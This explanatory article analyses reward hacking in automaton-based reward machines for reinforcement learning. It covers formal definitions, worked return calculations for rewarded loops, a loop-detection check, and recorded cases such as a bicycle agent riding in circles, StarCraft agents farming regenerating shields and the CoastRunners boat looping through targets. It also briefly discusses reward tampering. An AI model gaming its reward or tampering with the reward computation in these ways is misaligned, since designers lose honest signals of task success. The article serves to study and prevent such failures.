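# Reward hacking in reward machines and other automaton-based reward functions

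## What a reward machine is and what counts as hacking one

A reward machine is a finite automaton that computes the rewards for an agent in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more reward. The automaton takes in named events from the agent's environment, such as "coffee picked up", changes state when they occur, and outputs a number at every step. A designer usually picks these numbers by hand. Training pushes the agent towards behaviour that makes their sum large, but the agent can reach a large sum without doing the job the designer had in mind, which researchers call reward hacking.

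Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) proposed reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. They reasoned that because somebody has to program every reward function anyway, the agent could be shown the program's structure and use it to learn faster. The designer still had to make sure the rewards captured the task.

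### States, events and the return

The usual model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, and the reward for a step depends only on that step. A policy gives, for each state, the probability of taking each action. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the learning algorithm searches for a policy that maximizes the expected return.

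Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, give a tidied definition of the automaton. A simple reward machine has

- a finite set U of machine states, with an initial state u₀;
- a set F of terminal states, which end the episode and which may be empty;
- a transition function, which maps the current machine state and the set of events that hold at this step to the next machine state;
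- a reward function, which maps the same pair to a real number, the reward constant.

The machine is "simple" because it outputs a plain number. In the general version, each machine state has its own reward function over environment states and actions, so a designer can also penalize, for example, the force a robot applies to its joints.

The labelling function takes one step of the environment (the state, the action and the resulting state) and returns the set of events that are true of that step. A simple reward machine receives no other input, so any fact about the environment that the labelling function leaves out cannot affect the reward.

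### The office example

The standard illustration is a small grid of rooms. The agent moves one cell at a time in four directions. Some cells hold coffee stations, one is the office, and several hold decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. The task is to bring coffee to the office without breaking anything. In the 2020 version the machine has two ordinary states and these transitions:

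| Machine state | Events at this step | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee yet) | coffee, no decoration | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | decoration | terminal | 0 |
| u₀ | neither | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (coffee in hand) | office, no decoration | terminal | 1 |
| u₁ | decoration | terminal | 0 |
| u₁ | neither | u₁ | 0 |

Suppose the agent reaches a coffee station on its fourth step and the office on its ninth. No event occurs during the first three steps, so the machine stays in u₀ and outputs 0. On the fourth step the labelling function returns {coffee} and the machine moves to u₁, still with reward 0. No event occurs on steps five to eight. On the ninth step the labelling function returns {office}, and the machine moves to a terminal state and outputs 1. With γ = 0.9, the value Toro Icarte and colleagues used in their grid experiments, the return is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. A twelve-step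 route would return 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31, so discounting alone favours the shorter route.

The 2018 original has two absorbing states instead of terminal ones. The machine never leaves them, and they give no reward. Its delivery edge also has a looser condition, "office" with no mention of decorations, so it would give a reward of 1 even if a decoration broke on the same step as the delivery. That cannot happen on this grid, because the office and the decorations occupy different cells. It could happen with another map or labelling function, and the same automaton would then reward something its designers meant to rule out.

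The step onto the office cell earns 1 if the agent has already been to a coffee station and 0 if it has not, although the position, action and next position are the same in both cases. The reward therefore depends on history and is not Markovian over positions alone. A policy based only on position can also fail, since the agent may need to cross the same corridor in one direction before getting the coffee and in the other direction afterward.

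The remedy is to let the policy see the machine state as well. The states of the product process are pairs (s, u) of an environment state and a machine state. When an action takes the environment from s to s′, the pair moves to (s′, u′) with the same probability, where u′ is the machine state that the transition function gives for the events of that step. Stepping onto the office cell in u₀ is now a different transition from stepping onto it in u₁, so the reward is Markovian again. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a policy earns the same expected return in either description, so any ordinary learning algorithm can be used, and one that converges to optimal policies will find a policy that is optimal for the constants on the machine's edges.

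An ordinary reward function is a reward machine with one state. Every transition returns to that state, so the machine has no memory and the reward for each step depends only on that step. (For a simple reward machine, this requires events fine enough to distinguish the steps that the reward function treats differently.) Anything that can go wrong with an ordinary reward function can therefore go wrong with a reward machine. A reward machine has a finite number of states, which limits its memory. It can record that the agent has picked up coffee once or twice, but it cannot keep an unbounded count, so a designer cannot use one to require exactly as many deliveries as pickups with no cap on either.

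### Where the automata come from

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) warn in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* that specifying a reward machine by hand is laborious and prone to errors that can lead to unintended behaviour in robots. Designers have looked for ways to avoid specifying machines by hand.

An older way to specify a reward machine starts from temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, with operators such as "eventually" and "always". *LTL and Beyond* (Camacho et al., 2019) argued that designers can specify rewards in a range of such languages and have software translate them into reward machines. *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides by Alechina and Logan, explains the translation for formulas about finite runs. Software turns the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the event sequences satisfying it. The designer then assigns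 a reward of 0 to most transitions, 1 to those that reach an accepting terminal state, and minus infinity to those that reach a rejecting one. According to the slides, any optimal policy for such a machine satisfies the formula if the formula can be satisfied. However, the automaton's size is, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Tasks that never end need a different treatment because they have no final state at which to give the reward.

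Their office machine also shows how much the constants are a matter of choice. It gives a reward of minus infinity for breaking a decoration, where the original gives 0. Under the original constants, an agent that cannot reach the office gets 0 whether it stands still or breaks every decoration it can find.

More recently, researchers have begun using language models to draft reward machines. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an algorithm that prompts a language model for the automaton and uses it to speed up learning. In *ARM-FM*, Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had a model write the automaton, the code for the labelling function and a description of each machine state, while a second model criticised the drafts. One of their reasons was that even hand-crafted rewards are open to reward hacking. In *RM-VLM*, Parac, Ardon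 and colleagues (2026) compared drafted machines with expert-written ones on twelve short tasks, with ten runs of each. The two were equivalent in 114 of the 120 runs, and the other six drafts were malformed. When the model was given the experts' list of events, all 120 drafts matched. This is decent evidence that language models can translate a task into a machine when the task can be stated in a sentence. The comparison did not test whether the experts' machines were right, and the agents in the experiments were trained on those machines rather than on the drafts.

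### What makes a reward hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied the first formal definition. They take two reward functions, a proxy that the agent trains on and a true one that expresses what the designer wants, and write J for the expected return of a policy. Relative to a given set of policies, the pair is hackable if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

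J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and moving to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return.

Their small example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. It becomes hackable if the robot can clean a room with some probability in between. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic nine times in ten, scores an average of only 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 on the true reward.

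Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant or both rank all policies in the same order. The abstract omits the second case, in which the proxy is as good as the original. An expected return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Unless one reward function is constant or both give the same ranking, some small change of policy raises one sum and lowers the other. For a finite set of policies, such as the deterministic policies of a finite process, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always an unhackable proxy that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

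For a reward machine, the proxy is the written automaton with its constants. The true objective is a property of whole event sequences, which the designer has in mind and may never have written down. In the office example, the property is roughly that the agent gets coffee, later reaches the office, and breaks no decoration before then. The property depends on the real events, which can differ from the detected ones if a detector reports coffee that is not there. Each run either has the property or lacks it, and a policy does better on the true objective the more often its runs have it. The theorem covers only finite processes with Markovian rewards, but the true objective can be made to fit if a second automaton can track the property and reward it. Adding that automaton's state to the product process makes both rewards Markovian.

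By this standard even the office machine is hackable. Suppose the floor is slippery, so that a five-step route past the decorations succeeds nine times in ten, while a twelve-step detour always succeeds. With γ = 0.9, the short route has an expected return of 0.9 × 0.9⁴, about 0.59, against 0.31 for the detour. The short route earns the higher return even though the detour better meets the objective, taken as the probability of a clean delivery. Few people would call this reward hacking, since the agent still delivers the coffee most of the time. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will happen. Actual hacking requires a policy that gets a high return from the written machine but does badly by the objective. An agent might follow such a policy if the machine rewarded every pickup and let the agent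 pick up coffee forever.

### Tampering, failed learning and patrols

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates two sources of loopholes. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a misspecification in the reward function. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that computes the reward, such as the code or the memory register that holds the signal. For example, Super Mario World allows a player to run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score. In an automaton, gaming means taking existing transitions and collecting the constant rewards assigned to them, while tampering would mean overwriting the stored machine state or the reward on an edge.

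Skalse and colleagues count tampering as a special case of hacking but find the boundary imprecise, because a reward function could in principle be written to forbid tampering wherever its effects show up in the state. For the agent, there is no boundary. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) explains that a bug in the reward function is part of how the environment works, so exploiting it is as valid as any other strategy. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) instead divides cases into flawed reward signals and environments with too few constraints, and notes that these overlap. This division is useful mainly because a designer fixes a flawed signal by changing what the machine rewards, and a loosely constrained environment by fixing its bugs. With reward machines, the purest cases of gaming involve no bug, since the labelling function, automaton and learning algorithm all work exactly as written.

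Bad behaviour can also come from poor learning. One of the methods that Toro Icarte and colleagues test breaks the office task into pieces and trains a separate policy for each, with a bonus for reaching the next machine state as soon as possible. The coffee policy therefore heads for the nearest coffee station, even when using another station would make the whole trip shorter, and the agent ends up taking a longer route. The reward machine doesn't cause this, because it gives more reward for the shorter route. A designer can often distinguish poor learning from flawed rewards by working out how much reward the intended behaviour would earn from the machine as written. If the agent earns less than that, it has learned poorly. If it earns as much or more without completing the task, the rewards are flawed, and better training is likely to make the behaviour worse. This test can fail, because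 some known examples of hacking are not optimal even for the proxy, as Skalse and colleagues note, and an agent may keep repeating a rewarded loop only because it never found anything better.

Loops raise a further difficulty because, for some tasks, the designer wants the agent to repeat them forever. The 2018 paper includes a machine for patrolling four marked locations in the office. It moves from u₀ to u₁ on reaching A, to u₂ on B, to u₃ on C, and back to u₀ on D. The first three transitions give a reward of 0 and the last gives 1, and there is no terminal state. In the 2020 paper, a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, receives a reward of 1,000 for every lap between two points, minus a small penalty for effort, and the best method completes about nine laps within the limit of 1,000 steps. Parac and colleagues likewise command an agent to go repeatedly to a red, a green and a blue triangle,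 and measure success by the number of completed cycles.

An agent that circles in any of these machines is doing the intended task. But as an automaton, a patrol looks just like a faulty delivery machine that rewards the same delivery repeatedly, because both have a loop that earns positive reward on each lap and gives the agent no reason to leave. A program that searches automata for such loops will find both patrols and faults, and someone who knows the task has to tell them apart.

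## Repeating a rewarded event when a loop pays

In a patrol task, the designer wants the agent to repeat a loop. But a machine for a task that should end, such as a single delivery, may contain an unintended rewarded loop. If the agent can get more reward by repeating that loop than by finishing the task, training pushes it to keep looping.

For an agent to gain by repeating a rewarded event, the automaton needs a loop with a positive reward per lap, and the environment has to let the agent trigger the loop's events repeatedly. Nothing in the loop can end the episode, and any time penalty must be too small to cancel the gain.

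Designers often have good reason to put loops into such machines, because agents can lose progress. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes a version of the office in which the agent drops its coffee when it steps on a decoration and has to go back for more. Without loops, the automaton would need extra states for every further time the agent might drop the coffee, so a transition back to "no coffee" is the natural choice. Castanyer and colleagues met the same issue when a language model drafted a machine for a task with a key and a door. The draft had no transition for dropping the key, and a person told the model to add one. If a machine also rewards each pick-up, to give the agent feedback before the end of the task, the transition back completes a loop that includes a reward.

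### How much a loop is worth

Suppose one lap takes T steps, and let w be the discounted sum of its rewards, counted from the first step of the lap. The next lap brings the same rewards T steps later, so it adds γᵀw, and the one after that adds γ²ᵀw. Looping for ever is therefore worth

w + γᵀw + γ²ᵀw + … = w / (1 − γᵀ).

An agent that maximises return prefers the loop if this number is larger than the best return it can get by finishing, measured from the same moment.

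A constructed example shows how the comparison works. The machine rewards the agent for picking up coffee, charges it p for putting the coffee down again, and ends the episode on delivery:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no coffee) | coffee picked up | u₁ | 1 |
| u₁ (coffee in hand) | coffee put down | u₀ | −p |
| u₁ (coffee in hand) | coffee delivered | terminal | 5 |

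All other steps have reward 0, and the discount factor is 0.95. At the coffee station, the agent can pick up and put down coffee on alternate steps. Delivery to the office comes 10 steps after the first pick-up.

With p = 0.5, a two-step lap has a discounted reward of 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, so looping for ever is worth 0.525 / (1 − 0.95²) = 5.38. Delivering straight away is worth 1 + 5 × 0.95¹⁰ = 3.99. The agent therefore gets a higher return by staying at the coffee station for ever, picking up the same cup and putting it down.

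Raising p makes the loop less attractive. The two values are equal when p is about 0.643, and looping has the higher value for any p below this threshold. If the office is 20 steps away instead of 10, delivery is worth 2.79 and the threshold rises to about 0.766.

| Cost of putting down, p | Lap reward | Looping for ever | Delivery after 10 steps | Delivery after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.38 | 3.99 | 2.79 |
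| 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.44 | 3.99 | 2.79 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.46 | 3.99 | 2.79 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.51 | 3.99 | 2.79 |

With p = 0.7, an optimal agent delivers the coffee in the smaller building and loops in the larger one. The automaton, its constants and the lap reward of 0.3 are the same in both buildings, so the automaton alone is not enough to predict whether the agent will deliver or loop.

The threshold also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, it rises from 0.643 to 0.899 for the nearer office, because a higher γ gives later laps more weight. In general, when γ is close to 1, a T-step loop with lap reward W is worth roughly W / (T(1 − γ)). This grows without limit as γ approaches 1, while a delivery can never be worth more than 6. So for every positive lap reward, there is a discount factor at which looping is worth more than delivering. Raising γ to help the agent plan further ahead may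 therefore give it a reason to repeat a loop that was previously harmless.

One might hope that the agent would loop for a while and then deliver. If it makes k laps first, its return is

(1 − γᵏᵀ) × (value of looping) + γᵏᵀ × (value of delivering).

This is a weighted average of the two values, so it always lies between them. When looping is worth more than leaving, every extra lap raises the return, so the agent never leaves.

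A time limit changes this. If episodes last 100 steps, p is 0.5 and the agent can see the clock, the best policy is to make 44 laps and then deliver the coffee just in time. The agent completes the task in every episode, so a designer could notice the problem from the average time to delivery but not from the success rate.

The designer can also subtract a penalty c from the reward at every step. This lowers the value of looping by c / (1 − γ) and the value of delivering by less, because the penalties stop after a delivery. With p = 0.5, a penalty of about 0.123 per step is enough to make delivery the better choice in the smaller building, and about 0.381 is enough in the larger one. At 0.381, even a successful delivery has a negative return, which gives the agent a reason to end the episode in any way the machine allows.

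### Stepping back in order to step forward

The loop can be as short as a single transition from a machine state to itself. *Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) studies machines for a grid world in which the agent must walk to a target. In one version, the agent gets a small reward r whenever a step reduces its distance to the target, and a larger reward R when it arrives. Steps away from the target carry no penalty.

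An agent standing next to the target can thus step away for 0 and step back for r. The discounted lap reward is γr and the lap lasts two steps, so this is worth γr / (1 − γ²) for ever, against R for arriving at once. The agent takes the shortest path only if

r < R(1 − γ²) / γ.

Levina and colleagues derive the same condition by adding pairs of back-and-forth steps to the shortest path and comparing the returns. They also consider a map with two targets in opposite corners, where reaching either one is enough. Every move brings the agent closer to one of the targets, so it earns r on every step, and the condition becomes r < R(1 − γ).

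With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the limits are about 0.21 for one target and 0.1 for two, so a reward of 0.15 would be safe with one target but not with two. Unlike in the coffee example, the conditions do not depend on the distance to the target, because the agent can wait until it is one step from the end to choose between looping and finishing. The coffee loop is available only at the coffee station.

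In their experiments Levina and colleagues used r = 0.1 and R = 1,000, which is far inside both limits, and their agents found the shortest paths. So the analysis shows that the machine can go wrong and the experiments show that suitable constants prevent it. The paper has no experiment with constants on the wrong side of the limit.

### If no loop has a positive lap reward

The machines that Alechina and Logan derive from temporal logic avoid the problem because the agent can collect their only positive reward only once, at the end. Designers who want to reward intermediate progress can use the weaker condition that no loop in the automaton has a positive lap reward. This puts a fixed limit on the total reward the agent can collect.

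Let B be the largest sum of reward constants along any path that starts in u₀ and visits no machine state twice. The path with no transitions counts, so B is at least 0. If a run, stopped at any step, has visited some machine state twice, the transitions between the two visits form a loop. The loop's rewards sum to 0 or less, so removing it does not lower the run's total. Repeating this until no machine state occurs twice leaves a path whose total is at most B. The original run's total was no larger, so it was also at most B.

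The same limit holds for the discounted return. Write Gₜ for the sum of all rewards up to and including step t. Rearranging the terms gives

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = (1 − γ)(G₀ + γG₁ + γ²G₂ + …).

The weights on the right, (1 − γ), (1 − γ)γ and so on, add up to 1, so the discounted return is a weighted average of the running totals. No running total exceeds B, so the discounted return does not exceed B either.

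In the coffee example, p = 1 satisfies the condition and B is 6. In the last row of the table, looping is worth 0.51 even though the lap reward is 0, because the agent receives the reward one step before the charge and discounting shrinks the charge slightly. The agent's running total only moves between 1 and 0, so it cannot build up.

This result limits the gain from bad behaviour, but it doesn't make finishing the task the best choice, because a loop-free path that does something else may have a higher return. Suppose the coffee machine with p = 1 had another transition that gave a reward of 2 and ended the episode when the agent handed the coffee to a colleague in the next room, one step after the pick-up. The return would be 1 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.90. The agent would still deliver the coffee to an office 10 steps away, for a return of 3.99, but not to one 20 steps away, where the return would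 be 2.79.

An experiment by Levina and colleagues is consistent with this. In another of their machines, the agent receives minus its distance to the current target on every step, and 0 on reaching it. No reward is positive, so no loop can have a positive lap reward. Agents trained on this machine found the shortest path when they had one target to visit, but settled on worse solutions when they had to visit two or three in order. Levina and colleagues do not describe what these agents did, and they leave the cause to future work.

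A likely explanation is that reaching the first target leaves the agent worse off, because the machine then penalizes its distance to the second. With γ = 0.9, an agent that hovers next to the first target, at distances of two and one, loses about 15 in total. If the second target is 20 steps further on, the agent loses about 101 by walking there, so it should hover. This would also explain why Levina and colleagues found the shortest paths again after they raised the final reward from 0 to 10,000 for two targets and 100,000 for three.

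Castanyer and colleagues try to close this gap with a second condition. They claim that if no loop has a positive lap reward, and the reward for reaching the goal is larger than all the reward the agent can collect without reaching it, then any policy optimal for the machine is also optimal for the original task. In their proof sketch, the large final reward means that the best policy always looks for a path to the goal.

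That argument works when the agent can be sure of reaching the goal and only has to decide whether to do so. It fails when the agent has to choose between options that might not reach the goal. Suppose a machine gives 0.5 for picking up a key and 1 for getting through the door, and the agent has time to try one of two keys. The easy key is always within reach but opens the door only 80% of the time. The reliable key always opens the door, but the agent reaches it only 85% of the time. Without discounting, the easy key has an expected return of 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, and the reliable key has 0.85 × 1.5 = 1.275. Both conditions hold, yet the agent maximises its expected return by choosing the key that gets it through the door less often. The error is small here, and it shrinks as the designer makes the intermediate rewards smaller compared with the final one.

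The same paper describes an agent that stopped at partial progress. In a set of robot-arm tasks, the initial reward values led the agent to grasp the object but not move it to its target. A person then rescaled some of the rewards without changing the events. Castanyer and colleagues call the behaviour a local optimum, which suggests that the agent had failed to discover the higher reward for completing the full task.

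### Searching the automaton for loops

Since a machine has finitely many states, a program can check for loops with a positive lap reward. It treats the automaton as a graph, with the machine states as points and the reward constants as lengths of the arrows between them. A textbook method for shortest paths, Bellman–Ford, does the job once the signs are reversed:

1. Give u₀ a total of 0 and mark all other machine states as not yet reached.
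2. Go through all transitions. If a transition from u to v with reward r gives v a higher total than it has so far, record the new total.
3. Repeat step 2 as many times as there are machine states, counting terminal ones.
4. If any total still rises in the last round, the automaton has a loop with a positive lap reward that the agent can reach from u₀.

The method works because, without such a loop, the best path to any state never visits a state twice. That path has fewer transitions than there are states, so the last round cannot improve anything. The program finds the loop by tracing back the transitions that produced the last increases. It can leave out transitions with a reward of minus infinity.

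Castanyer and colleagues print most of the machines they used, so anyone can try this on them. They write that none of their machines has a loop with a positive lap reward. For most of the printed machines this is right. In two of the key-and-door tasks, for example, losing a key costs exactly what picking it up earned, and in another it costs 0.1 more. The machine for the robot arm is an exception. Its main transitions are these:

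| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (start) | gripper near object | u₁ | 0.2 |
| u₁ (near object) | object grasped | u₂ | 0.4 |
| u₂ (object grasped) | object let go | u₀ | −0.4 |
| u₂ (object grasped) | object near goal | u₃ | 0.8 |
| u₃ (object near goal) | success | u₄ | 1.5 |

Letting go of the object returns the machine to u₀, but the penalty of 0.4 cancels only the reward for the grasp. The agent keeps the 0.2 for approaching the object and can earn it again on the next step, since the gripper is still near the object. The loop of approaching, grasping and letting go therefore has a lap reward of 0.2 + 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2. A penalty of 0.6 for letting go would have removed the problem.

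Whether an agent would use this loop depends on how fast the gripper is. Suppose γ is 0.99, the value in the paper's grid-world and Minecraft-like experiments, and the events come at equal intervals. If they are two steps apart, looping forever is worth 3.55 and the rewards on the way to success are worth 2.77. If they are three steps apart, looping is worth 2.45 and the rewards on the way to success are worth 2.71. The agent also receives the environment's own reward for success, which adds to the value of finishing. A gripper probably needs more than a few steps to close and open, so the loop may well have been harmless. Castanyer and colleagues do not report any agent using it.

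The loop remained even though the language model that criticised the drafts was instructed to look for unintentional loops and for reward sizes that would allow reward hacking, and a person had adjusted this machine's constants. The check above takes a few lines of code and would have caught the loop.

### False alarms and missed loops

The search uses only the automaton, so it also reports loops that are impossible in the environment. Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) give an example in *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, from a task where the agent must keep visiting a red, a yellow and a green region while avoiding a blue one. One cycle in their automaton requires the agent to be in the yellow and green regions at the same time, which is impossible because the regions do not overlap.

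A more exact search runs on the product process, where a loop must return to the same environment state and the same machine state. This excludes loops that are impossible in the environment. Shehab and colleagues define cycles this way, for a different purpose. But the product process of even a small grid world has far more states than the automaton, and that of a robot arm has infinitely many. If actions have uncertain results, the program must also calculate how likely the agent is to complete the loop, which amounts to solving the whole decision problem.

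The exact search can also miss cases where the agent repeats a rewarded event many times. If a coffee station has fifty cups and the agent throws each one away instead of putting it back, the number of remaining cups falls on every lap, so the environment never returns to an earlier state and the search finds no loop. With the constants of the coffee example and p = 0.5, the fifty laps are still worth 5.35, almost as much as the 5.38 for looping for ever. The simpler search on the automaton does report this loop, which is a good reason to run it first and then check whether the agent can repeat each reported loop in the environment.

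Other loops the search reports will be intended, as in a patrol. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) builds reward machines for tasks that never end, with a positive reward on every transition that counts towards satisfying the task. It also adds a reset from every machine state to the initial one, so every machine state lies on a loop and a search would report loops throughout the machine.

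A designer can deal with this by removing the transitions that the agent should repeat from the graph, then searching the rest for loops with a positive lap reward. Any such loop lets the agent earn reward without doing the part of the task that is supposed to recur. Shah and colleagues build a similar rule into the reward itself. Their method lists the paths and cycles in the automaton that lead to an accepting state. It rewards the agent for each transition along one of them, but only once until the agent next reaches an accepting state, so an agent that circles without reaching one earns nothing after the first lap. This requires a larger state space, because the policy's input must include which transitions have already been rewarded.

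### Adding up several machines

Designers may also add up the rewards from several machines, for example one for the task and one for each rule. The machines read the same events, so together they act as one large machine whose state lists the current state of each. The relevant lap reward is that of the combined machine.

If one machine gives 2 for a lap and another subtracts 1, the agent still gains 1 per lap, so the penalty only makes reward accumulate more slowly. If the first machine gives 1 and the second subtracts 2, the agent loses 1 per lap, and a search of the rewarding machine alone would raise a false alarm.

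A rewarded loop is harder to notice when the penalty for it applies only once. Suppose one machine gives a bonus of 1 every time the agent takes a short cut through a forbidden room. A second machine subtracts 3 the first time the agent enters the room, then moves to a final state with reward 0. After three short cuts the agent's total reward is 0, and each later short cut adds 1. The penalty machine looks sound on its own because it has no loop with a positive lap reward and its penalty is three times the bonus. The combined machine does have such a loop, with a lap reward of 1, in the part where the penalty machine has already reached its final state.

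Whether the short cut pays off in the long run depends on the discount factor γ. If the agent can repeat it every T steps, the total discounted reward is 1 / (1 − γᵀ) − 3. With γ = 0.95, this is positive when T is 7 or less and negative when T is 8 or more. A larger one-off penalty moves the break-even point, but an agent with a discount factor close enough to 1 still gains from repeating the short cut. Letting the penalty machine reset, so that it can apply the penalty again, addresses the cause.

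When the rewards of several machines are summed, any loop in the combined machine is also a loop in each part, though a part may go round its loop several times or stay in one state. So if no part has a loop with a positive lap reward, the combined machine has none either. A designer can therefore check the machines one at a time instead of checking the combined machine, which can have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states for ten machines with three states each. If a machine fails the check, the designer then needs to see whether the other machines cancel the reward from its loop.

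The sum must also include rewards from outside the machines. Castanyer and colleagues train their agents on the machine's reward plus the environment's own reward. This is harmless in their tasks, where the environment rewards only success. But if an environment also rewarded something the agent could repeat, the agent could still collect reward from a loop even if the machine passed every check.

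### Published cases

Reports of trained agents that looped through the states of an explicit reward machine to collect its rewards are hard to find, and none of the papers above contains one. The well-known cases of looping, such as a simulated boat that repeatedly hits the same targets instead of finishing its race, come from ordinary reward functions. The lack of reports is weak evidence that reward machines are safer, since many of them give a reward only at the end. Researchers also tend to publish the machine that worked and leave out the versions they corrected, so such failures could be common during development but rarely published.

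The nearest case comes from Shah and colleagues, who trained agents on the sum of an automaton's reward and a simple bonus. In the task with the coloured regions, the agent gets a bonus of 1 for each visit to one of several small purple areas. The bonus is in effect a second machine with a single state and a rewarded loop. Under a standard method that rewards the agent only when the automaton reaches an accepting state, agents never completed a round of the coloured regions and collected an average bonus of 103.4. Under the method of Shah and colleagues, they reached an accepting state twice per run on average and collected an average bonus of 45.3. In a harder task, where a robot has to press two buttons repeatedly, agents trained with the standard method completed no rounds and collected an average bonus of 118.8, while those trained with the method of Shah and colleagues averaged 2.6 accepting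 visits and a bonus of 30.4. The bonuses under the standard method varied widely between runs.

These agents did neglect the task for a reward they could repeat, but the constants may not be the cause. Shah and colleagues attribute the failure to how rarely an untrained agent completes a round by chance. Their test of different weights on the automaton's reward supports this explanation. With a weight of 100, even their own method produced no accepting visits and a bonus of 62.7, although a single completed round would have added as much as 100. With a weight of 300, agents completed two rounds on average and their bonus fell to 37.2. At the lower weight, the intended behaviour would probably have earned more than the agents' actual behaviour, so the failure looks like poor learning. A nearby repeatable reward makes such failures more likely, because the agent finds it long before it finds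 the end of the task.

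## Recorded cases in ordinary reward functions, redrawn as automata

Researchers have recorded several agents, all trained on ordinary reward functions, that kept repeating a rewarded event instead of doing their task. An ordinary reward function is a reward machine with one state, so anyone can draw these rewards as automata and find the loop each agent used. Although the cases are several years old, the loops are in the rewards and the environments, so a better learning algorithm would be more likely to find them.

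### Charging for the way back

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for progress towards the goal and did not charge it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. In simplified form, the reward is this automaton:

| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
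|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | one metre closer to the goal | u₀ | 1 |
| u₀ | one metre further away | u₀ | 0 |
| u₀ | goal reached | terminal | R |

The grid-world machine of Levina and colleagues has the same form. A bicycle cannot go back and forth as an agent can on their grid, but riding in a circle has a similar effect. If the circle has radius ρ and the goal is outside it, the distance to the goal falls by 2ρ and then rises by 2ρ on each lap, so the agent collects 2ρ for riding 2πρ metres, or 1/π (about 0.32) per metre. Riding straight to the goal earns 1 per metre, but only until the agent arrives. Ignoring R and discounting, circling earns more in total than riding straight to the goal once the agent has ridden more than π times the starting distance to the goal.

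If R is small, the best policy for this reward is to ride up to the goal and then circle beside it forever. A bicycle is also stable in a steady turn, so circling is easy to learn for an agent that is still learning to balance.

A penalty of 1 for every metre lost would have removed the incentive to circle. Any route that returns to its starting point loses as many metres as it gains, so a lap of any shape would earn 0. A smaller penalty q leaves a lap reward of 2ρ(1 − q), which is still positive. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered the circling during development and went on to solve the task.

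*AI Finds A Way*, the 2026 collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, includes a case of the same form from the computer game StarCraft II. A benchmark published in 2019 rewarded teams of agents for damaging enemy units, counting losses of both hit points and shield points. The shields of one of the game's races, the Protoss, regenerate. The agents learned to hold back when they could have destroyed these units, wait for the shields to recover, and damage them again.

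If a shield has S points, the agents earn a reward of S on each lap, because they lose no reward when the shield recovers. Subtracting the shield points an enemy regains from the agents' reward would bring the lap reward to 0, as with the bicycle. The benchmark's developers patched the exploit. Mikayel Samvelyan, who supplied the account, doesn't report any scores or how many teams behaved this way.

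### Paying for events in order

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, in which an agent steers a boat in the racing game CoastRunners. The aim is to finish ahead of the other boats, but players also get points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI used the game's score as the reward and assumed it would reflect how well the agent raced.

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each circuit to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than human players'. According to an OpenAI passage reprinted in *AI Finds A Way*, that score was also higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

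DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaping reward, which is extra reward for steps toward a goal. Shaping rewards can change the optimal policy unless they are potential-based. These points were part of a game made for people, who understand that they are supposed to race, and were not added to help an agent learn.

The reward can be drawn as an automaton with one machine state and a transition from that state to itself, which gives c points for every target hit. A circuit of the lagoon then has a lap reward of 3c. If the targets never reappeared, the automaton would be the same, but the lagoon would yield only 3c in total and the boat would have to leave it to earn more.

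The remedy for the bicycle does not work well here. Subtracting c each time a target reappears would cancel the reward from looping, but also the reward for hitting targets during a normal race, since those targets reappear too. Instead, the automaton's states need to record where the boat has been.

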